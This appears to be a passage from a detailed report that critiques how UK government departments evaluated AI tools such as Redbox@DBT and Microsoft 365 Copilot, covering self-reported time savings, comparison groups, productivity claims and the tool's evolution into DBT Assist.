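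The analysts also had to decide which costs and risks to count. Leaving out i.AI's spending on the original program is right if the question is whether DBT should continue, because the government cannot get that money back. It would be misleading if the question were whether departments should write their own AI tools in the first place. The evaluators said they would include environmental costs and risks to the department for Copilot. They did not say so for Redbox@DBT, though a fair comparison would need to include the same items for both tools.

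### The wait for the report

DBT published its Copilot evaluation on 28 August 2025, about eight months after that pilot ended, according to the department's *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025). The Redbox evaluation followed 13 months later, almost a year and a half after its own trial ended. Some delay was likely because the second phase depended on findings from both tools, but that explains only part of the wait. BIST gave no explanation for the delay when it published the report.

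The delay may not have affected DBT's own decisions, because senior leaders could have seen the findings long before the public did. Chivite-Matthews and colleagues wrote that evaluations inform decisions to continue, improve or discontinue a project. Other departments choosing between building a tool and buying one in 2025 had the published Copilot results but not the Redbox ones. By the time they could read both, DBT had renamed the tool's successor DBT Assist, and the evaluation described a version built on a model from early 2024.

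## The same department's pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot

DBT's pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot is the closest comparison to the Redbox trial. The same evaluators studied both tools, and the Copilot pilot ended in the month the Redbox trial began. Both evaluations relied on a one-week diary, interviews and usage data. The team agreed a standard way of handling extreme time-saving estimates and applied it to Copilot and to its other AI evaluations. The main difference is that DBT developed Redbox@DBT itself but bought Copilot ready-made.

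Copilot also had a wider range of uses than Redbox and could draw on any work files its user had permission to open. Its most common use in the diaries was transcribing or summarising meetings, with 234 of 1,424 entries. Summarising research, which is much closer to Redbox's purpose, had only 45.

### Licences, diaries and interviews

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences for UK-based staff from October to December 2024, according to its report *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). DBT gave about 70% of them to volunteers, who had to agree to take part in the evaluation. It assigned the other 30% at random, within grades and directorate groups, so that the users would better resemble the department's staff.

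The evaluators asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without it. Those who had not used the tool were supposed to return a diary too. The evaluators received 312 diaries, 300 of them with consent for analysis, and reported a response rate of 32%.

Volunteers wrote 82% of those 300 diaries. About 35% of the roughly 700 volunteers completed one (about 246 diaries), compared with 18% of the roughly 300 randomly chosen staff (54 diaries). The evaluators noticed the imbalance but did not weight the results to correct it, because satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. With only 54 people in one group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The evaluators did not list a similar test for time saved, so the time-saving figures may reflect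 the experience of enthusiasts more than that of the department.

Microsoft's usage data covered everyone with a licence. In an average week 64% of them used Copilot at least once, and on an average working day 30% did. The daily share for Redbox@DBT was similar, at about a quarter. Copilot users averaged 1.14 actions per working day, so most of them used it only occasionally.

In February 2025 the evaluators interviewed 13 pilot participants, including two who had never used their licence. They also consulted six colleagues without licences, five in a focus group and one by email. They called these colleagues a control group but did not ask them to keep diaries, so they had nothing to compare the users' diaries with. They had no data from before the pilot either. For Redbox@DBT they planned to survey people before and after they got access, which would at least provide a baseline.

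### Time saved and lost

The evaluators calculated the time saved on a task by subtracting the time it took with Copilot from the user's estimate of the time it would have taken without it. If the user had discarded the output, or would not have done the task without Copilot, they counted the time spent as a loss instead. For example, if an official spent half an hour generating an image that would have taken two hours by hand, the saving would be an hour and a half. If the official would not have made the image without Copilot, the evaluators would record a loss of half an hour.

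| Task | Diary entries | Mean hours saved, unadjusted | Mean hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Searching for existing information | 57 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing written documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
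| Summarising emails | 153 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

The evaluators left out 13 of the entries when they calculated the savings, mostly because users had misread the question or combined several tasks.

The adjustment is a sensible correction for AI's tendency to create work, but it is severe. If Copilot summarises a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted, the calculation gives the summary no value, even though it may be worth having. The time saved on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for this sort of reason, though a chart in the same report gives the adjusted figure as 0.7.

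The averages also overstate the saving on a typical task, because a few large savings raised them considerably. When the evaluators plotted the unadjusted savings, every kind of task centred on roughly zero, and most of the extreme values were positive. The typical user may still have saved some time, since a saving of ten minutes would be hard to tell from zero on a chart marked in hours.

DBT did not publish a figure for time saved per day. The website Resultsense (2025) credits the pilot with 26 minutes, but that figure comes from the larger cross-government trial. Multiplying each task's adjusted average by its number of entries gives a total of roughly 600 hours across the 300 diaries, or two hours per person in the week, which is 24 minutes per working day. If the people who returned no diary saved nothing, the average across all 1,000 licences would be about seven minutes. The real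 figure was probably between seven and 24 minutes, provided that the users' estimates were right.

### Watching people work

The evaluators tested those estimates by watching 11 members of staff do invented tasks in February and March 2025. Three people with Copilot and three without analysed a dataset in Excel, then presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. Another three with Copilot and two without wrote a summary comparing two reports, then a short email about it. A researcher who did not know who had used Copilot marked the work for accuracy and quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

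| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot did very well at summarising, the task most relevant to Redbox. Its users finished 29 minutes sooner than people without it, and their summaries were more accurate. But the comparison group had only two people, so one slow reader could account for much of the time difference.

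Time and quality have to be measured together, as the spreadsheet and slide tasks show. People with Copilot made the slide almost eight minutes faster, which a diary would have recorded as a saving, but the slide was far less accurate. Because it presented the results of the Excel analysis, mistakes in the first task may have carried over into the second. The two tasks together took just under 36 minutes with Copilot and 39 without, so Copilot saved only about three minutes on work that a colleague would probably have had to redo.

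The evaluators concluded that the sessions followed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias in the users' estimates had therefore had little effect. This conclusion is too generous, because the results agreed with the diaries for summaries and emails but conflicted with them for the other two tasks. Diary writers reported saving more than half an hour on data analysis, whereas the observed Copilot users were slower at it. Eleven people are too few to establish which is right, and the evaluators themselves advised treating the sessions with caution.

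A larger test of this kind would be well worth running, but it is easier to run before staff become attached to a tool. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in a repeat of a study of software developers by the research organisation METR. The first study, using data from early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. When METR began a larger study that August, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers think this probably made their estimate of AI's benefit too low, since the people who gained most from AI were the most likely to decline.

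### Who was satisfied

Of the 300 people who returned usable diaries, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Another 19% did not answer. Users were satisfied with the result in 80% of the tasks they recorded, but in only 57% of scheduling tasks and 54% of presentation tasks.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly by age, gender, grade or previous experience of AI. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied than others and more likely to recommend the tool. One user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said Copilot had "levelled the playing field". Another, with a hearing disability, could relax in meetings because they could easily recover anything they missed. Some people who spoke English as a second language said Copilot helped them write more professionally.

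The interviews are better evidence for these benefits than the statistics. The evaluators published 34 significance tests on training and health conditions and accepted results at the 90% confidence level. At that level, about three of the 34 would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences. The result for neurodiverse users' satisfaction only just met the threshold.

People who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied, and the evaluators took this as a sign that self-led training works better than the department's formal sessions. That may be true, but people who like a tool are also more willing to spend their own time learning it, and the diaries can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

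The evaluators found Copilot best suited to jobs with a lot of administration or documents, such as human resources, communications and commercial work. They considered it less useful in policy and legal roles, where context and exact wording matter more. The evidence for this is slight, because they interviewed one person from each of 13 types of role, and an annex to their report shows that none of them had a legal role. If the finding is right, it would be discouraging for Redbox@DBT, which DBT intended partly for policy papers.

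### False outputs and checking

The evaluators asked whether users had ever seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact. Of the 300, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure. Most of the rest did not answer. These figures are shares of people over the whole pilot, so they do not measure how often Copilot's outputs were wrong. Heavy users also had more chances to encounter an error. In interviews, people who used Copilot only to polish their own emails said they had not seen false information.

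Some interviewees checked everything Copilot produced, while others were less thorough with work they did not plan to share. Users said that checking emails took less time than it would have without Copilot in 51% of cases, while checking presentations took longer in 30% of cases. Less checking time could mean that the drafts were cleaner or that people trusted them too much, but the diary did not measure which.

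Uncertainty about the rules also held some people back. Staff confused Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate Microsoft tool they could also use, and one person admitted being too hesitant for fear that information might be sensitive. DBT cleared Redbox@DBT for Official-Sensitive documents, which could have removed some of that doubt if users knew about it.

### Time saved and productivity

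The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, the amount of useful work done per hour, and this finding attracted the most attention. When an official finishes a briefing an hour early, the department gains only if the briefing is better or the official does something useful with the time. Some interviewees said they had moved on to policy and strategic work. Others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime, which may well have been good for them but did not produce more work.

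The evaluators said that productivity had not been a key aim and that they had collected little data on it. Their most direct evidence came from the six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement in the work of people who had them. This is not surprising, since few people would be able to tell if someone in another team saved two hours a week.

DBT's lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that Copilot had none. Suppose a team normally produces 100 briefings a quarter, give or take ten, and Copilot raises this to 105. A count for one quarter would probably look normal despite the real gain. The evaluators had no estimate of output. To show that Copilot made no worthwhile difference, they would have needed an estimate of its effect on output that was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a gain of that size.

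Some press coverage lost this distinction. Civil Service World quoted the finding accurately but put "no productivity improvement" in its headline. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft Copilot Study*, wrote that satisfaction rose "while productivity did not". Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* was more careful, noting that productivity had not been the main focus.

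To answer the question, the evaluators would have had to decide what counts as output in each team. A team that answers letters could count replies and measure how long they take. Policy work is harder to measure because one good briefing may be worth more than three poor ones. Someone would have to judge quality without knowing who had used AI. The evaluators would also have needed the same measurements from before the pilot and from similar staff without Copilot.

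DBT had picked about 300 licence holders at random, so the staff in the same grades and directorates whom it had not picked would have made an excellent comparison group. Tracking both groups would have come close to a proper experiment, and even surveying both would have helped. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 2,535 people without Copilot in its own trial, according to *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*.

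Measuring only the person who uses the tool may still not be enough, because other people also handle the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks on their own, the delay came in code review, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Similarly, an adviser in a ministry may draft a submission in half the time, but it may wait just as long for lawyers and senior officials to clear it.

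### The response and the missing costs

The closest DBT came to a public response was a blog post a few weeks after the press reports. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) summarised the results on time, satisfaction and the groups that benefited, and users' concerns about security and the environment. It did not mention the productivity finding. None of the three press articles included a comment from DBT or Microsoft.

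The August 2025 report did not include the planned cost-benefit analysis or an estimate of Copilot's environmental impact, which had put some staff off using the tool. Thomas and Woolgar described work on both as still under way that September.

Whether Copilot is worth its cost depends on how much of the saved time officials use well. If, for illustration, a licence cost £25 a month and an hour of an official's time cost £30, Copilot would need to produce 50 minutes of extra useful work a month to cover its cost. The diary writers estimated that they saved more than eight hours a month. The most pessimistic average, which assumes that everyone else saved nothing, is about two and a half hours. On that lower figure, Copilot would cover its cost if officials put a third of the saved time to good use, but not if they spent almost all of it correcting slides and waiting for clearance.

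## Two larger Copilot trials and what a comparison group adds

DBT was one of twelve organisations in a much larger trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested the tool with 20,000 government employees, and those who answered its survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also took part and ran its own trial until March 2025. Unlike GDS and DBT, DWP surveyed a large group of staff without Copilot as well as the users, and it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

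### How GDS arrived at 26 minutes

According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 users answered a survey near the end of the trial. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts averaged the answers, counting the top range as 60 minutes and every other range as its midpoint. An answer of 15 to 30 minutes would count as 22.5.

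The 60-minute cap lowers the average, because some people in the top range will have saved more. The bottom range raises it, because someone who lost ten minutes a day could only choose "none or less than 5 minutes", and the midpoint of that range is a small saving. DBT's diaries did count losses, which may be one reason the two sets of results differ so much for some tasks. DBT's users saved nothing on average when making presentations and lost time when scheduling meetings, while GDS reported savings of 19 minutes for presentations and nine for scheduling.

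GDS calculated that 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days over a full working year. The government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, turned this into "nearly 2 working weeks" per person, or enough to give 1,130 people a full year back. GDS and the press office did not state how many working days or hours they had assumed, but the 1,130 gives a clue. If 20,000 people save 13 days each, they save 260,000 days, and dividing by 1,130 gives a working year of 230 days. That is a five-day week with six weeks off for leave and public holidays. With a working day of 7.5 hours, which is a guess, the calculation is:

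26 minutes × 230 days = 5,980 minutes, or about 99.7 hours

99.7 hours ÷ 7.5 hours = 13.3 working days

Thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks, so the press release understated the government's own figure. Whoever wrote it may have treated the 13 as calendar days, since a fortnight has 14.

The conversion also assumes that people save 26 minutes on every working day of the year, although they gave their estimates after three months at most. Some received their licences only at the end of October, and Christmas disrupted the final month. The figure of 1,130 also assumes that all 20,000 people saved as much as the 7,115 who replied. A note to the press release describes the savings as an average across all 20,000, which cannot be right if most of them never gave an estimate.

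On the day of the press release, ministers told Parliament that the trial had used a "robust methodology", according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentary committee asked how the government had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes and warned that the figure might not represent the time people really saved. GDS had been more careful than the ministers, advising readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research and acknowledging that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved.

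### How DWP used its comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot licences to 3,549 central office staff, who had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues. In February 2025 it surveyed all of them, and 1,716 (48%) replied. In March it surveyed a random sample of 9,300 staff without licences, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas, and 2,535 (27%) replied. DWP published the evaluation on 29 January 2026.

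Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails, searching for information and summarising meetings. If users spend less time on these tasks than otherwise similar colleagues, the difference is an estimate of the time Copilot saves. Unlike DBT's diaries and GDS's survey, this method doesn't require people to imagine how long a task would have taken without the tool.

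Comparing users with non-users works only if the two groups are alike in other ways, and DWP's were not. The users had considerably more experience of AI and had been far keener to get Copilot. To correct for this, the analysts used regression, a statistical technique that estimates the difference between users and non-users with the same characteristics. They added the characteristics to the regression in steps.

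| What the analysts adjusted for | Estimated saving (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| All of these and interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| All of these and experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

Adjusting for enthusiasm nearly doubled the estimated benefit. It might have been expected to shrink it, because enthusiasts tend to rate a tool generously. DWP's explanation was that people interested in AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like refining their emails.

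An invented example shows how this could happen. Staff interested in AI spend 60 minutes a day on a task without Copilot and 40 with it, while other staff spend 40 without it and 20 with it, so Copilot saves everyone 20 minutes. If 90% of users but only 30% of non-users are interested in AI, users average 38 minutes and non-users 46, a gap of only eight minutes. Comparing users with non-users separately within each group gives the correct saving of 20 minutes.

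DWP's explanation is plausible, but DWP asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months. Someone who was lukewarm at first but came to love the tool might remember having been keen. The regression would then compare that person with keen non-users, who on DWP's account spend longer on their tasks, and the estimated saving would be too large. Anyone quoting the 19 minutes should also quote the unadjusted ten, since nearly all the difference comes from adjusting for a single question about attitudes.

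The 19 minutes is also an average of the savings on the eight tasks, not a total for the day. The savings ranged from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes. Taken literally, these figures mean that someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours a day.

That is hard to believe, because when DWP asked users directly, only 30% said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The tasks overlap, so people may have counted the same minutes more than once. An official who finds research, summarises it and puts the summary into a paper has done three of the eight tasks. DWP's summary still presents the 19 minutes as the time each user saved per day, and so does *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026), a news report on the evaluation.

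On a seven-point scale, users were 0.56 points more satisfied with their jobs than non-users and 0.49 points more satisfied with the quality of their work. DWP considered both differences medium-sized. Its analysts had chosen their eleven main tests before collecting any data and set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But people were judging the quality of their own work, and nobody else marked it. When DBT had a researcher mark slides without knowing who had used Copilot, the slides made with it were much less accurate. DWP also had no survey from before the trial, so some of the users may have been happier in their jobs to begin with.

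### Why 26 minus 19 means little

GDS asked people for their total saving, while DWP's figure is an average per task. The two also converted answers differently. DWP used the bottom of each range, so an answer of 15 to 30 minutes counted as 15 minutes, where GDS's method would give 22.5. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate their savings by seven minutes a day.

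GDS's trial also covered many kinds of work in twelve organisations, including front-line services, while DWP's covered only central office staff in one. The press release for the GDS trial quotes a DWP work coach who had used Copilot with a customer, although DWP's evaluation states that Jobcentre staff had no access to Copilot in the DWP trial.

DWP's users also answered a question much like the one in the GDS survey. Of all users, 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% less than 30 minutes. Converted in the same way as GDS's answers, these give an average of about 37 minutes, compared with GDS's 26. Neither figure depends on a comparison group, so the 11-minute gap must come from differences in the people, the timing or the wording. Such differences could easily explain a gap of seven minutes too.

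### Why people misjudge their own savings

People are often poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's study of software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), participants expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had slowed them down. The slowdown is out of date because AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people's recollections of how much time they saved are no more reliable.

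Something similar happens with much shorter tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,237 people expected AI to make them faster at simple tasks. AI made no difference to their times, but they reported less effort. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that a task would take 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. These predictions were about tasks far simpler than writing a briefing, so the size of the error may be different for that kind of work. The finding on effort is more useful here, because an official who finds a task less tiring with Copilot may honestly report that it was quicker even if it wasn't.

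Relying on volunteers adds to the problem. Half of DWP's users said they had been extremely interested in getting a licence. By February, 77% were extremely interested in keeping it beyond the end of March, and DWP acknowledged that this may have influenced their answers about time saved. Savings appear smaller in the annual survey of all civil servants. Dunton (2026) reported in *People Survey 2025* that a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with the GDS average of more than two hours. The comparison is rough because many respondents will not have had a paid Copilot licence.

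Non-response, which also made DBT's diary results uncertain, can have an even larger effect. If half of a tool's users report saving 30 minutes a day, and the other half save nothing and don't reply, the true average is 15 minutes. In the GDS trial, only about 36% of the 20,000 licence holders replied, so the average for all of them depends heavily on what the other 64% saved.

| Average saving of those who did not reply | Average for all 20,000 |
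|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 18 minutes |
| None | 9 minutes |

The top row is probably an overestimate. Only 2% of survey respondents had never used Copilot, while Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The measures differ, but they suggest that people who used the tool were more likely to answer the survey. The bottom row is an underestimate, because many busy people use a tool and ignore the questionnaire.

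Checking is easy to leave out of an estimate as well. One of the 19 users DWP interviewed had gone back to make sure that Copilot's results were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the task by hand from the start. Users who skip this step will report larger savings. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a mathematical model of the cost. In the model, a worker who trusts the AI too much by a factor of m looks faster but loses this many minutes once missed errors are counted:

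loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error, and ln is the natural logarithm. A worker with the right amount of trust has an m of 1 and loses no time. If finding an error takes ten minutes, the loss is about three minutes when m is 2 and nine minutes when m is 3, so the loss grows faster than the misplaced trust.

The paper proposes measuring the extra errors that reach the finished work alongside the time saved, and working out how serious an error must be to cancel out that saving. If a tool saves 20 minutes per document but lets through one extra error in every ten documents, it breaks even when an error takes 200 minutes to fix. A mistake in an internal note may be less serious than that, while one in a tariff offer could be far more serious. GDS and DWP did not count errors in finished work, so this calculation is not possible for either trial.

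Because DWP used a comparison group, it did not need people to guess how they would have worked without Copilot. Its results still depended on how long people said they spent on each task, and on who chose to volunteer and reply.

### What random allocation adds

If a department assigns a tool at random, enthusiasm cannot affect who gets it. With enough people, the groups with and without the tool will be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure, so analysts do not have to guess which characteristics to adjust for.

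Microsoft had already run a similar trial. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, about half of whom were randomly chosen to receive Copilot. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft, used records that its software keeps automatically rather than asking workers how they spent their time. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes per working day. This average includes people who hardly used the tool, so it is the relevant figure for an employer considering licences for everyone. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week for those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks.

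Time spent in meetings did not change significantly, although people used Copilot more in Teams than in Outlook or Word. The records measure how long someone spent reading emails, but not the quality of their replies. Random allocation can also affect who takes part. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because each participant had only a 50% chance of getting a licence.

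The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, a supplement to the Treasury's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, advises government evaluators to choose an experiment over other methods whenever one is feasible and appropriate. It also advises them to collect data before the tool is introduced, describe exactly what the comparison group is using instead, and record which AI model they tested. The current version dates from July 2025, after all these trials had ended.

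The guidance suggests that departments randomise who gets the tool, when they get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use it. Randomising the timing is often the easiest to defend to staff because everyone eventually gets the tool. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group.

One of its hypothetical examples involves a tool much like Redbox, a department's LLM that summarises documents for civil servants who write briefings for ministers. The evaluators randomly choose which of these officials get the tool and survey all of them beforehand. Both groups then record how many briefings they write and how long each takes. An independent expert marks a random selection of the briefings without knowing which officials had the tool, and the evaluators check a sample of the LLM's output for invented facts. In the hypothetical results, a briefing takes 3 hours 15 minutes with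 the tool and 4 hours 55 minutes without it, and the quality scores are almost identical. The evaluators would then know that the tool saved 100 minutes per briefing without reducing quality.

In their July 2024 blog post, DBT evaluators Laing and Coyne called for random allocation in trials of public-facing tools, though they said it might not always be feasible. The fuller framework, an annex to the department's *Evaluation and performance analysis strategy and playbook 2024 to 2028* (2025), describes LLMs in general as "particularly well suited" to small randomised trials. It allows before-and-after comparisons of the same people as a fallback, and DBT planned this kind of comparison for Redbox@DBT. The plan was within the department's own rules, since Redbox was an internal tool and the framework allowed weaker methods.

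### How much evidence an internal tool needs

There is a good case for evaluating internal tools quickly, even if the evidence is weaker. An official who gets a poor summary can throw it away, whereas a business that gets wrong advice about export rules from a chatbot may act on it and never find out why things went wrong. DBT's strategy also calls for evaluation effort in proportion to a product's cost, scale and risks, and lists whether a service faces the public as a factor. The department's evaluators had more than 40 digital products to cover.

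Fast evaluation is useful because AI tools change so quickly that a careful study may describe a product nobody uses any more. Love (2026), in *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments*, reported that DBT had completed more than a dozen experiments, aiming to finish each within a few weeks. The teams look for the smallest meaningful test and decide in advance what result would justify continuing. For a tool that searches personnel policies, they asked whether it could answer common questions accurately enough for staff to stop asking the human resources team. Such a test lets a team drop a bad idea early, and it measures accuracy directly instead of asking people whether they feel quicker.

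A randomised trial can also be too small to detect a modest time saving. Suppose the time officials spend on documents has a standard deviation of 60 minutes a day. Under a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (60 ÷ d)² people for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of d minutes. Detecting a saving of 20 minutes would require 144 people in each group, or 288 in all, and the Redbox trial had about 200. Measuring everyone's time beforehand would reduce the number needed, but a trial of that size would probably still have failed to detect a saving of five or ten minutes.

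The case against relying on quick evaluations is that people use their numbers to make much bigger decisions. The government presented the 26 minutes as part of its drive to save £45 billion. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported a saving of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, warned in May 2026 that a single productivity estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). The weaknesses it identified included self-reported surveys (Digital Watch, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*).

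Internal tools can also do serious harm when the document involved is a negotiating strategy. Unlike a quick survey, a good comparison has to be run before everyone has the tool.

A sensible rule would be to match the evidence to the decision. A few weeks of testing and some interviews are enough to decide whether developers should keep working on a tool, but not to estimate for a finance ministry how many hours it will save across a department. Where licences or places are limited anyway, drawing lots for them takes little extra work and provides a comparison group.

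DBT could have done this with Redbox@DBT by giving half of the 200 participants access in December and the other half in early February, then surveying both halves at the end of January. With 100 people in each group, DBT would have had a good chance of detecting a time saving only if it was about 24 minutes a day or more. DBT could also have had someone mark a sample of briefings from each group, and no one would have waited more than two months for the tool.

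## From Redbox@DBT to DBT Assist

DBT kept its tool running beyond April 2025, the last month for which it had guaranteed trial users access. Senior leaders evidently approved an extension, because that July Boyse, Lilu and colleagues (2025) described Redbox as a current product in *Strengthening European digital sovereignty with AI-powered tools*. They had shown it to colleagues in France and now said it was fluent in French, whereas the department's public record had described a tool that worked in English.

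The visitors had come for a French government hackathon, where they built a fact-checking program called FactVerifAI. It picks out the checkable claims in a text, searches the web for evidence on each one, and has an LLM score how well the evidence supports it, from 0% to 100%. Boyse and colleagues suggested using it to verify the evidence that Redbox cites. That might catch some false statements, but not omissions. Searching the web for claims from an Official-Sensitive paper could also reveal its contents.

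### i.AI retires the original

While DBT went on developing its copy, i.AI closed the original Redbox. It announced the closure on 23 October 2025, according to its list of publications, *Insights*, and retired the code that December. Falling demand does not seem to have been the reason. The government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives about 2,000 users in February 2025 and 5,330 at the peak. i.AI's project page, *Building better government*, gives totals of more than 6,000 users, 150,000 chats (about 25 per user) and 1.3 million messages (nearly nine per chat).

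i.AI built Redbox when departments had no access to Copilot or ChatGPT, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record of the tool. By late 2025, large technology companies were offering secure LLMs inside software that officials already used, often under existing contracts. i.AI named Copilot and Google's Gemini as the replacements. Its engineers moved to other projects, including tools to speed up planning decisions and help probation officers.

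To support the switch, the press release claimed that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year. That estimate came from the Government Digital Service's survey, which did not compare Copilot with Redbox. Evaluators were studying the two products together in early 2025, but the government cited no results from that work when it announced that development of Redbox would stop. It therefore justified the switch publicly by the wide availability of commercial tools and offered no evidence that they worked better than Redbox.

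### A new name and a different interface

By then DBT's version shared little with i.AI's except the name. Dennen and Chernbumroong, who work on the tool, explained in February 2026 that users who saw the word "Redbox" expected the central government product. The department therefore renamed its version "Assist". Dennen and Chernbumroong later changed this to "DBT Assist" in their post because other parts of government already had a GCS Assist and a Survey Assist.

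The main change for users was that they could choose a "Tool" for a particular job instead of starting with a blank chat box. Redbox@DBT had to infer from the wording of a request whether someone wanted a search or a summary, whereas users now make that choice when they open a tool, such as one for checking ministerial papers. The developers can also write detailed instructions for each job, which i.AI had avoided doing in its all-purpose chatbot.

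DBT Assist still includes chat. A screenshot published by Dennen and Chernbumroong shows a chat page for analysing documents, drafting, brainstorming, and searching government sources and the web. So DBT Assist is a general assistant with specialised tools added, although its developers describe it as an alternative to a general-purpose chatbot.

The developers also had to design much of the interface themselves, because the government's standard website components were not made for chat or for answers that appear while the model is still generating them. DBT created its own versions but kept the familiar government look, and made citations point to specific pages. The developers wanted officials who upload an Official-Sensitive document to feel confident that the system will handle it properly. A familiar design can give them that confidence, though it is the access controls and storage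 that protect the document.

### Checking submissions and finding company records

The Submissions Checker reviews drafts of submissions, the papers in which officials ask ministers for decisions. It comments on a draft's quality, including the clarity of the argument and the strength of the evidence, so that the official can fix problems before someone more senior sends the paper back. Dennen and Chernbumroong quote a policy adviser who called the tool "impressive" and compared it to "an independent pair of eyes".

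This is a safer job for an LLM than summarising an unfamiliar report, because the author knows the draft and can ignore a bad comment. But the tool could falsely reassure officials. It may have nothing to check a plausible but wrong figure against, and an official who gets no criticism may stop looking for errors. DBT could test the tool's value by counting how many submissions come back for correction with and without it. Dennen and Chernbumroong reported only the adviser's opinion that it saved time.

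InvestLens answers questions about a company with information extracted from internal databases. DBT records its dealings with companies in a system called Data Hub. In *Using single sign-on and MCP to safely connect AI*, Mills and Chernbumroong (May 2026) described how their team had connected DBT Assist to Data Hub for the Office for Investment, whose advisers help companies invest in Britain. They did not mention InvestLens by name, but this use of DBT Assist is very similar.

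Before the connection existed, an adviser preparing to meet a company had to find its records in Data Hub, copy the useful parts and paste them into DBT Assist. Now the adviser can ask about DBT's previous interactions with the company and get an answer that cites the original records. The adviser can then add information from other sources to produce a briefing.

The link uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs request information from other systems. DBT runs its MCP server on a private network with no outside access, and staff use the same login they use for DBT Assist. The developers plan to add more detailed permissions, which suggests the first version had fairly coarse access controls.

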